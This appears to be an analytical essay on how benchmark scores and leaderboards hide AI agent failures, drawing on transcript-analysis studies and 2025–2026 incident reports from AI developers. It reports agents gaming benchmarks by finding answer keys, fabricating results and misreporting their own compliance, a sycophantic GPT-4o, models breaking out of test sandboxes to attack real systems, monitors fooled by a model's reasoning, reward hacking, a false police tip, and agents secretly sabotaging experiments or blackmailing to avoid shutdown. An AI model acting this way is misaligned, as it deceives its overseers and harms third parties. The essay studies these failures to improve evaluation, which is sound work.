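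A leaderboard for research taste could reinforce existing habits more directly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models by how closely their proposals match what researchers in the same field went on to publish. If a field neglected near misses, a model that proposed studying them would score lower. Some of that penalty would be justified, since expert reviewers gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

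### Before and after a leaderboard

Researchers could test whether leaderboards change research questions by tracking papers on two similar safety topics, one that gets a leaderboard partway through the study period and one that never does. Readers who didn't know the publication dates would sort the papers by whether they try to raise a score, examine near misses or explain failures.

The study would have to report the number of papers that explain failures as well as their share of the total. Suppose 20 of 100 papers explain failures before the leaderboard opens and 30 of 300 do afterwards, while the comparison topic stays at 20 of 100. The share has halved, but the number of these papers has risen by ten. The leaderboard may have attracted newcomers to the topic without drawing anyone away from studying causes. If the number had fallen from 20 to 10, the critics would have a much better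 case.

Timing makes a leaderboard's effect hard to isolate, because people tend to open leaderboards on topics that are already becoming popular. They may also wait until they understand a failure well enough to test for it, when fewer questions about its causes remain. A leaderboard that closes for an unrelated reason, such as its maintainer changing jobs, would provide better evidence. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that many benchmarks never become widely used, and those could serve as a comparison group. Scores on others quickly approach the maximum, which is a kind of closure, but researchers may then leave because they have solved the problem.

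Following individual researchers would also help. *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks* links leaderboard results to the teams behind them and finds that beating the best score is a turning point for many of the people involved. The same records could show what those people study next.

A funder could avoid the timing problem by running an experiment in a fellowship programme. Half the teams would receive the scores from a set of safety tests, and the other half would receive the same scores plus transcripts sorted by how close each run came to failure. Every team would then propose its own project. If 30% of the first group and 50% of the second chose to study near misses or failure causes, the experiment would need about 90 teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Baig and colleagues collected 93 human-written proposals from two cohorts of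 Anthropic's fellowship, so a programme of that size might need four cohorts.

A cheaper study of how leaderboards affect the choice of research topic could use AI agents as participants and be run within days. Chen and colleagues told their agents which failure to work on, so their results don't show whether an agent with a free choice would pick a failure that already has a leaderboard.

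## What researchers found when they read the transcripts

Giving researchers transcripts can change what they study only if the transcripts contain information that the scores leave out. Several teams have checked whether they do through transcript analysis, which means systematically reading the transcripts of agents' runs to learn how and why the runs ended as they did. Language models do much of the reading because people can't read thousands of long transcripts.

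### From a question to a finding

Kirgis and colleagues call the practice log analysis, and their principles for it amount to five steps. Suppose a tester wants to know how often the airline agent changes a booking without checking the date.

1. Choose a question, because it determines which errors matter. Someone looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, should try to miss as few as possible, since a person can easily dismiss the false alarms. Someone estimating how a behaviour relates to success has to limit both kinds of error.
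2. Check that the record is complete. A reader who hasn't seen the agent's instructions can't tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one.
3. Write a rubric, a set of rules for labelling a run. The tester starts with a broad question, reads some transcripts and adds conditions, for instance that a lookup earlier in the conversation counts.
4. Compare the labels with human labels, preferably on transcripts that nobody used to write the rubric.
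5. Relate the labels to outcomes. If agents cheat almost only in runs that fail anyway, cheating can't have raised the score much.

In the last step, the tester might find that agents that check their work succeed more often. That wouldn't show that checking caused the success, because better agents may check more.

### Half the tasks were faulty

τ-Bench Airline is a real benchmark much like the airline test. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a policy document while it looks up and changes bookings. Researchers usually report pass^k, the chance that all of k repeated attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If c of n runs of a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is

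pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successful ones. With eight successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%.

Pass^k, unlike an average, depends on whether failures cluster in the same requests. In the airline test, the agent ran each of 50 requests four times, and 184 of the 200 runs passed. If the sixteen failures came from four requests that the agent always got wrong, pass^4 is 46/50, or 92%. If they came from sixteen requests that it got wrong once each, pass^4 is only 34/50, or 68%.

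Kirgis and colleagues ran 13 models on the benchmark, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that stronger agents failed relatively often, because that pattern suggests a problem with the task. Two language models then read failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key and judged whether the agent or the task was at fault. Finally, the researchers checked every task themselves.

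Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade, so an agent could fail by obeying the rules. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents scored only about 1.6% on them.

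Part of that rise could come from the way they searched, because a search that starts with the tasks agents fail will tend to remove hard ones, whether or not they are faulty. But a team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark separately, and the two teams agreed about 41 of the 50 tasks, so most of the faults are probably real.

The model judges flagged nearly all of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but they also flagged many sound ones. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the faulty ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. Discarding every task GPT-5 flagged, without checking, would have removed 12 sound tasks.

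Researchers also found differences in the transcripts between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same pass^5, but the customer talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the policy about four times as often. The ratio is rough because it comes from 13 tasks, and both models are now old. Still, an airline would want to know which of two agents with similar scores gives in more often to pushy customers.

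Better benchmarks could fix some of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues found. Once somebody corrects an answer key, nobody has to read transcripts to find that fault again, and a leaderboard could have a column for resistance to persuasion. But somebody first has to find out which corrections and columns are missing. Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark wouldn't need log analysis, but they argue that nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will take.

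### Passing runs that broke the rules

Estimates of how many passing runs contain a near miss vary widely. Rabinovich and colleagues' figure of 8–17% covers only skipped lookups. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) also counts other violations, such as telling customers things the data don't support, and reports problems in 27–78% of successes on τ-Bench. If only runs that followed procedure count as successes, pass^4 falls to between 2% and 24%, and the ranking of the models changes.

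Much of the variation in near-miss rates comes from how a violation is defined. According to *Willful Disobedience*, a Claude model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message in 128 of 140 runs. The test's rules forbid this, but it rarely affects the result, and counting it would make almost every run a near miss. The type of task matters too. In *PolicyGuide*, a standard agent's near-miss rate per record-changing action was 25.4% on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks.

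Another objection to faulting these runs is that if the customer got the right refund, it doesn't matter how the agent got there. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, not just record whether it succeeded once. This is a good answer for the skipped lookup but a weak one for an agent that combined a message with a tool call.

Transcripts also show that agents break rules in different ways. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long sets of rules, describes recurring patterns in failed runs. Some agents followed an official-sounding request that conflicted with a standing rule. Some ran a required check and ignored the result, and others skipped the check and carried on as if it had succeeded. A reminder to check might help an agent that forgets, but it would do little for one that runs the check and ignores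 the result.

*HANDBOOK.md* also finds that agents' reports on their own work are the least reliable part of the transcript. One agent claimed strict compliance and gave a case-by-case account of it that was wrong. Researchers therefore can't save time by reading only the agent's summary.

### A leaderboard that publishes its logs

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard used both to rank models and to study the causes of failure. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The leaderboard shows accuracy and cost, and the team also released the logs.

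A language model searched 2,184 of the transcripts, about a tenth of the total, for behaviour that accuracy didn't reveal. In eight cases, agents that were supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's answer instead, on a site for sharing datasets or in a paper. Some noticed this and didn't use the answer. Other agents invented plausible results when they couldn't get a program to run.

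Customer-service agents made expensive mistakes. One charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Another refunded $200 for a delayed flight when the rules allowed $100.

The search also exposed a mistake in the evaluation. For τ-Bench Airline, the team had used the official agent from the benchmark's repository, which shows the model worked examples before it starts, and these included tasks from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on these runs when they discovered the leak, and they excluded the scores. They think they would otherwise have published inflated results.

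Their analysis of why runs fail is less reliable. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found an "environmental barrier", such as a crashed browser, in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. But the rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, so a successful run could hardly qualify, and the difference is not strong evidence that these barriers cause failures. Kapoor and colleagues say they can't tell whether removing an obstacle would have let an agent finish or only exposed the next problem. To find out, they would have to save the state of a run at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they couldn't afford.

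People checked 116 runs that a model had flagged across three benchmarks, and agreed with the model in 87%, 94% and 100% of cases. They didn't estimate how many cases the model had missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts in which it had found nothing.

The leaderboard helped research on why agents fail. Four members of its team, including Kirgis, later worked on the τ-Bench study, which used the leaderboard's software to run and record the agents. Ranking also requires testing many models in the same way, which makes their failures easier to compare. However, these researchers built the leaderboard partly because they wanted to study logs. Their work shows that a project can both rank agents and help explain their failures, but it doesn't show how many visitors to the leaderboard open a transcript.

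### Models that look for faulty tests

Researchers who want to read transcripts may not have time. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) cite evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens (short pieces of text) on a single task. They tested whether language models could search transcripts for four flaws in a benchmark: access to the answers, broken tools, easily guessed answers and unclear instructions about answer format.

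Five people graded transcripts on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether agents pass). Mohl and colleagues used 770 of these grades, along with transcripts in which they had planted flaws, to develop instructions for the models. They then stopped changing the instructions and compared the models' grades with another 742 from people. The percentages below are estimates for all the test transcripts, with a grade of 2 or 3 counted as a flaw.

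| Flaw | Cases people confirmed | GPT-5.4: flaws found | GPT-5.4: flags that were right | Sonnet 4.6: flaws found | Sonnet 4.6: flags that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to answers | 62 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Easy to guess | 19 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 10 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

Both models raised many false alarms, especially about tools. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, and installing some of the software is deliberately part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing software as a fault. In a newer version of τ-Bench, it also mistook ordinary conversation with a simulated customer for leaked information.

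The human labels are imperfect too, because the graders of the test transcripts could see what the models had flagged, which may have influenced them. The graders also often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw. The figures in the row for broken tools are very uncertain because there were only ten confirmed cases.

The models nevertheless found real problems in widely used benchmarks. One CORE-Bench task told the agent to run three programs and report the label of the orange line in the resulting chart. The agent read the label in the code that draws the chart and didn't run any of the programs. On SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, one found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Both runs would look like ordinary successes on a leaderboard.

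Critics of transcript analysis can object that it replaces one evaluation problem with another, since someone now has to evaluate the judge. The judge's error rates support this objection if the aim is to certify that a benchmark is sound. The errors matter less when the analysis is used to choose what a person should read next, because that person can discard the false alarms.

Errors also make reading more expensive, by an amount that the rule of three can estimate. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain a certain flaw, and finds none. If the reader catches a share s of the flaws, the number of transcripts required is about

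n = 3 / (0.05 × s)

Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80% of flaws and models catch 50%, so a tester would need 75 transcripts if people read them and 120 if models do. Sonnet caught 17% of broken tools, and at that rate the tester would need about 350.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that this still costs less than running more tests, because an agent has to reprocess its growing record at every step, whereas a judge reads the finished record only a few times. That is probably true of computing costs. But the roughly 1,500 human gradings in the study by Mohl and colleagues took people's time, and somebody has to repeat part of that work for each new question. Kirgis and colleagues themselves think log analysis hasn't become standard because it is costly and nobody holds evaluators accountable for skipping it. If so, many researchers who rely on scores may already know what they are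 missing.

### Code that passes its tests

A passing score can hide security problems in code. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks with known security problems to seven agent systems, all running on the same model, and got 1,030 usable runs. An automatic check flagged 252 runs in which the code passed the available tests but looked insecure. After reading them, the researchers confirmed 170 failures, including 39 in which the agent had partly fixed the problem. The other 82 flags, about a third, were false alarms.

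The 170 cases are 16.5% of all the runs, but that isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code. Bai and colleagues chose tasks partly to find new types of failure, and didn't read the runs that the automatic check had cleared. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may do much better.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program that let outsiders run commands on a computer. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the input, but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. Even someone who thinks only outcomes matter has reason to read the code here, since the security hole is an outcome that the tests didn't cover.

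Bai and colleagues sorted the failures by what had gone wrong:

- In 82 cases (48%), the agent left out a necessary protection.
- In 52 (31%), it introduced a new vulnerability.
- In 36 (21%), it added a protection that an attacker could get around.

A second researcher independently judged whether the code in 35 of the flagged runs contained a clear failure, a partial one or none. The two researchers agreed on 28 of the runs, so the counts depend somewhat on who classifies the runs.

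The categories are useful for choosing a remedy. A rule that replaces known dangerous commands might prevent many failures of the first kind, but finding a weak protection requires someone to try to break it. The categories don't explain why the model wrote the code. Bai and colleagues suggest that it treats existing code as authoritative and works around it, which is plausible but untested. In 107 of the 170 cases, at least three of the seven systems left the same type of vulnerability in the same task. The cause may be the model, the tasks or the instructions, since the systems shared all three.

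Some of the systems included a second agent that reviewed the code, and Bai and colleagues found that these reviewers rarely caught the problem. But the study covered only failures that reached the final version. If a reviewer spotted a vulnerability and the system fixed it, the run wouldn't be among the 170, so the finding can't show how often the reviewers succeed.

### Causes become a leaderboard

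Once researchers have labelled the causes of failures, they can turn the labels into a new score. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, in which a model reads a failed run by a team of agents and must name the agent and step responsible. *ReCast* (2026) already compares methods on four such benchmarks. Explanations can also be scored. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model rates the reasons given for a failure on a scale of 1 to 10.

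These rankings reward work on the causes of failures, contrary to what critics of leaderboards would expect. But a method can score well without analyzing what caused a failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a later benchmark whose makers planted an error in each run. In one set of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. A rule that always picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right in 310 of them. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, was right 58.8% of the time.

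Small models trained on this benchmark scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error. The trained models' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 percentage points, while two larger models without that training lost no more than nine. The trained models had apparently learned where the reasoning usually stopped, and a developer who used them on real failures could fix the wrong step.

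On another benchmark, AFTraj, about two thirds of the test failures are planted and the rest are mistakes that agents made on their own. The most accurate of six methods was a simple classifier that uses signals from inside a language model. It found the first error in 62.0% of runs, just ahead of the model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 60.7%. But on the agents' own mistakes, the classifier was right only 30.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek. The classifier ranks first because so many of the test errors are planted, but DeepSeek would be the better choice for investigating a real failure.

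## Incident reports from AI companies

AI developers hold far more transcripts than outside researchers do, and they decide who reads them. Since 2025 some developers have published dated accounts of things that went wrong. Researchers can use these accounts to look for the four steps inside an organisation, checking what the scores were, what other records contained, who noticed the problem and what people studied afterwards.

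AI companies choose which incidents to report and write the reports themselves. They seldom mention when a good score was accurate or a worried tester was wrong, so a few cases can't show how often scores are misleading. The dates are more useful, because a three-month delay needs an explanation no matter who reports it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the release.

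OpenAI's update did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also spend time talking to each new model, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI relied on the metrics over the testers' impressions and launched the update. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and the next day it began returning all users to the previous version.

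The scores did not reveal the failure because no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and users' approval was a poor substitute because people tend to like agreement. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval probably helped cause the problem and then made the result look like an improvement. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so even a table with results for every change might not have shown a problem that came from combining them.

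It is harder to blame a lack of attention. The people who made the decision knew about the testers' doubts and gave them less weight than the numbers. That may have been a reasonable policy even though it led to a bad decision. Suppose one update in six is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 17% to 35%:

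(1/6 × 0.8) / (1/6 × 0.8 + 5/6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35

That would justify a closer look, though most of the updates that worried the testers would still be fine. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers felt uneasy about earlier updates, so outsiders can't work out the real figure.

Researchers hadn't neglected the failure either. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users and people who come to rely on them emotionally, but it hadn't made that work part of its launch process. Public tests of sycophancy also existed. Ren and colleagues included one in their 2024 comparison of safety benchmarks, although it measured only whether a model repeats the user's opinions. The connection between research and launch decisions failed, which is a different problem from researchers choosing the wrong questions.

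Afterwards OpenAI promised to test and score models for sycophancy as part of its launch process, and to let qualitative signals block a launch even when the numbers look good. The new tests may catch another sycophantic model, but only the second promise would help with a problem that nobody has identified yet. That promise is also harder for outsiders to check, since they may never hear about an update that testers blocked.

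### Three months in the logs

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents, and by the next day it had found three. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

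All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same explanation but relays Anthropic's statement, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

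Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions. PyPI, a public repository of Python software, had automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after one of the models published it, but Anthropic seems to have learned of this only when it read the transcripts.

A capture-the-flag score records whether the model found the flag, but not what mattered most here, which was whether the model stayed inside the practice network or strayed onto the internet. This doesn't show that reporting results as scores caused the delay, and Anthropic doesn't suggest that it did. In its July account, the company blames the unchecked internet connection, the lack of live monitoring and too little review of transcripts and network logs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic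 published on 31 August, adds that a large security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It doesn't mention score reporting either.

The delay fits the claim that people look at scores and leave transcripts unread. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that Anthropic believed the environments were sealed and so had little reason to look. A company that wrote up every test in prose could have made the same mistake, because the writer would also have needed a reason to open these transcripts.

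Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only after the runs had finished. A sample can easily miss rare events. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the July search. If reviewers had drawn 1% of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, it would have been 47%. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its samples.

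The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It disclosed this in a much longer assessment in September, after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. People outside the company had therefore prompted both discoveries, the first through a rival's disclosure and the second through preparations for an independent review.

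On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a related incident from a hacking test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), and its actions affected real people and organisations. This rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006 (about one in 23,500), because AISI had switched internet access on, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it. A count of incidents or near misses is hard to interpret without the number of runs that had a real chance of going wrong.

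### The explanation changes

Between July and September, Anthropic also revised its view of the cause.

| | July account | September account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main cause | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, made possible by the open connection |
| Why the models continued | They mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise | They leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
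| Evidence | Transcripts, including the models' written reasoning | Also altered reruns, follow-up questions and signals from inside the models |
| The model that stopped by itself | A cautiously hopeful sign | Possibly luck, since most reruns continued |

The July explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis, and that its first analysis was limited because the company wanted to disclose quickly. Its researchers tested the explanation by restarting the runs from chosen points and changing the evidence the model saw. Kapoor and colleagues couldn't afford this kind of experiment.

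The reruns showed that the Mythos and Opus incidents had different causes. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Stating the rules more clearly might therefore have prevented the Opus incident but done less to prevent the Mythos one, although a list of incidents would record both as unauthorised access.

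The third model, an internal research prototype, had stopped when it identified the systems as real. In July Anthropic cited this as one of its reasons for "cautious optimism", while warning that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When the researchers later restarted the run, the model usually carried on with the attack, so the first outcome was a poor guide to its later behaviour.

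Anthropic also used a table to summarise its most detailed investigation of a failure. The table covers three models and three behaviours, with colours from green to red showing how worrying each one was. Its entries are possible causes of the failure, such as ignoring evidence that the environment was real.

Earlier accounts of warning signs hadn't prevented the incidents. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both behaviours in its system cards, such as Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searching for users' login details. But the company had never tried a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within its limits and contained signs of both simulation and reality. Engineers had documented the eroded seals on the space shuttle's boosters just as openly, so documenting a near miss isn't enough to prevent an accident.

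### What Anthropic studied next

Anthropic turned the incidents into tests. In one test, the only way to solve a capture-the-flag task lies outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is unsure how much these scores reflect real-world behaviour. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

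Researchers examined models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single origin for the biased reasoning. It had become less common in newer models, and more training exercises on good behaviour reduced it further. A team that cared only about the new score might have stopped at that improvement, but Anthropic also reports that the origin of the biased reasoning remains unresolved.

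Scores may also have contributed to the incidents through training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, but it can sometimes earn them by cheating. Anthropic suspects that training tasks with this flaw played some part. To study the effect, its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to do harm to get high scores, and it misbehaved more severely than any of the released models they tried. The experiment provides little evidence about how scores affect researchers, but it gives them another reason to look at how a model earned its score.

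Anthropic had tried to remove such environments that spring, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for various faults. Human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A lack of records can't explain these mistakes, because the reviewers had the information available.

The company also checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Transcript analysis can fail in the same way if the reader, human or machine, accepts the model's explanation without checking it.

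### A tip to the police

In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts other cases into four groups, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

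In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

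Police told Fortune that they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic alerted them (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The spam label kept the tip from reaching detectives, but it gave nobody a reason to ask about its source.

This was a near miss for the murder investigation. Anthropic emphasised how little had happened, while the police emphasised the "real victims, grieving families" whom false information could hurt. In experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, descriptions like Anthropic's made people less careful.

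The cause is uncertain. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", where Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't obviously fit the tip. Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Haiku may simply have used bad judgement in a case its instructions didn't cover.

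The GPT-4o case looks different beside the others when one compares how long the companies took to notice.

| Event | When it happened | When the company noticed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 2–3 days |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July account | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
| Fourth hacking incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
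| False tip to the police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

OpenAI noticed its mistake fastest, even though scores most clearly influenced a decision in its case. It had released the update to the public and was watching how people reacted. The other events happened in tests or internal work, where no customers could complain. User feedback probably explains more of the difference in speed than the format in which each company recorded its results.

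### Failures that researchers went looking for

Researchers can look for failures before an incident happens. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented situations in which an AI agent might do harm, simulated them with models from six developers, and read the transcripts themselves. They found agents that secretly changed code, helped users hide fraud, mislabelled transcripts or coached people to disclose confidential information. They wrote these up as case studies so that developers could measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

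In one simulation, a research agent objected to an experiment and secretly made it ineffective. The job finished normally, which made its record misleading, and the agent reported a successful run. It admitted what it had done only after the fictional project leader asked whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any changes. A direct question had also worked best with Boyd's engineers.

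Lynch and colleagues ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11. Only one other model hid an intervention, and only once. The researchers warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 intervened in two runs and Opus 4.8 in five, but their 95% confidence intervals, about 3–30% and 11–47%, overlap heavily. The researchers also developed the simulation mainly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5, so another model might do worse in a version that nobody tried.

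A reader could still treat the chart of results as a leaderboard, and should keep in mind that Anthropic staff helped write the study, in which a competitor's model did worst. But all 240 transcripts are public, so anyone can check how the researchers labelled them. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from the hacking incidents, but has limited its other releases to protect the affected organisations.

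The study also tries to distinguish agents that don't recognise a harm from agents that recognise it and carry on, because the two kinds need different safeguards. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder conceal a payment to himself. In another run of the same simulation, it refused because it had worked out that the figures would mislead investors. The second transcript shows that the model could recognise the problem, which a reader couldn't learn from the failure rate or the first transcript alone.

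Case studies like these can lose their value once they succeed. An earlier set included agents that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those blackmail tests. Lynch and colleagues then had to look elsewhere for failures, and they found new ones that the old tests couldn't reveal, even though the better scores on those tests reflected real progress.

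### Sharing near misses

Companies could learn from one another's near misses if they were willing to report them. Wei and Heim found that fear of penalties discourages such reports in other industries. Aviation partly avoids this problem because American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, said in May 2026 that voluntary sharing suits lesser precursor events, which are similar to near misses.

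The hacking incidents are a good argument for sharing incident reports. Anthropic had held some of the relevant transcripts since April but did not find the first three incidents until three days after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies might still hesitate to share because of the legal risk. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face incident led to a lawsuit against OpenAI, and a company that discovers a near miss nobody else has noticed will probably consider that before disclosing it.

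Voluntary sharing also lets companies decide which near misses deserve attention. Like the airlines, Anthropic started with those that resembled a known accident. It first searched for escapes like OpenAI's, and it audited two benchmarks with particular care because OpenAI's incident had happened during one of them. This was a sensible place to begin, but it wouldn't have uncovered a false tip on a police website. The law may not help much with such cases, since a tip that went to spam would probably not be a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act.

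Developers have begun to publish more incident reports. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September 2026, and Anthropic says it is setting clear criteria for what it will report and when. Such reports would be much more useful to researchers if each one gave the number of runs that could have gone wrong in the same way and the number of similar events the company left out. Without those figures, researchers cannot tell whether a company has published many near misses because its model is unusually dangerous or because it discloses more than most.
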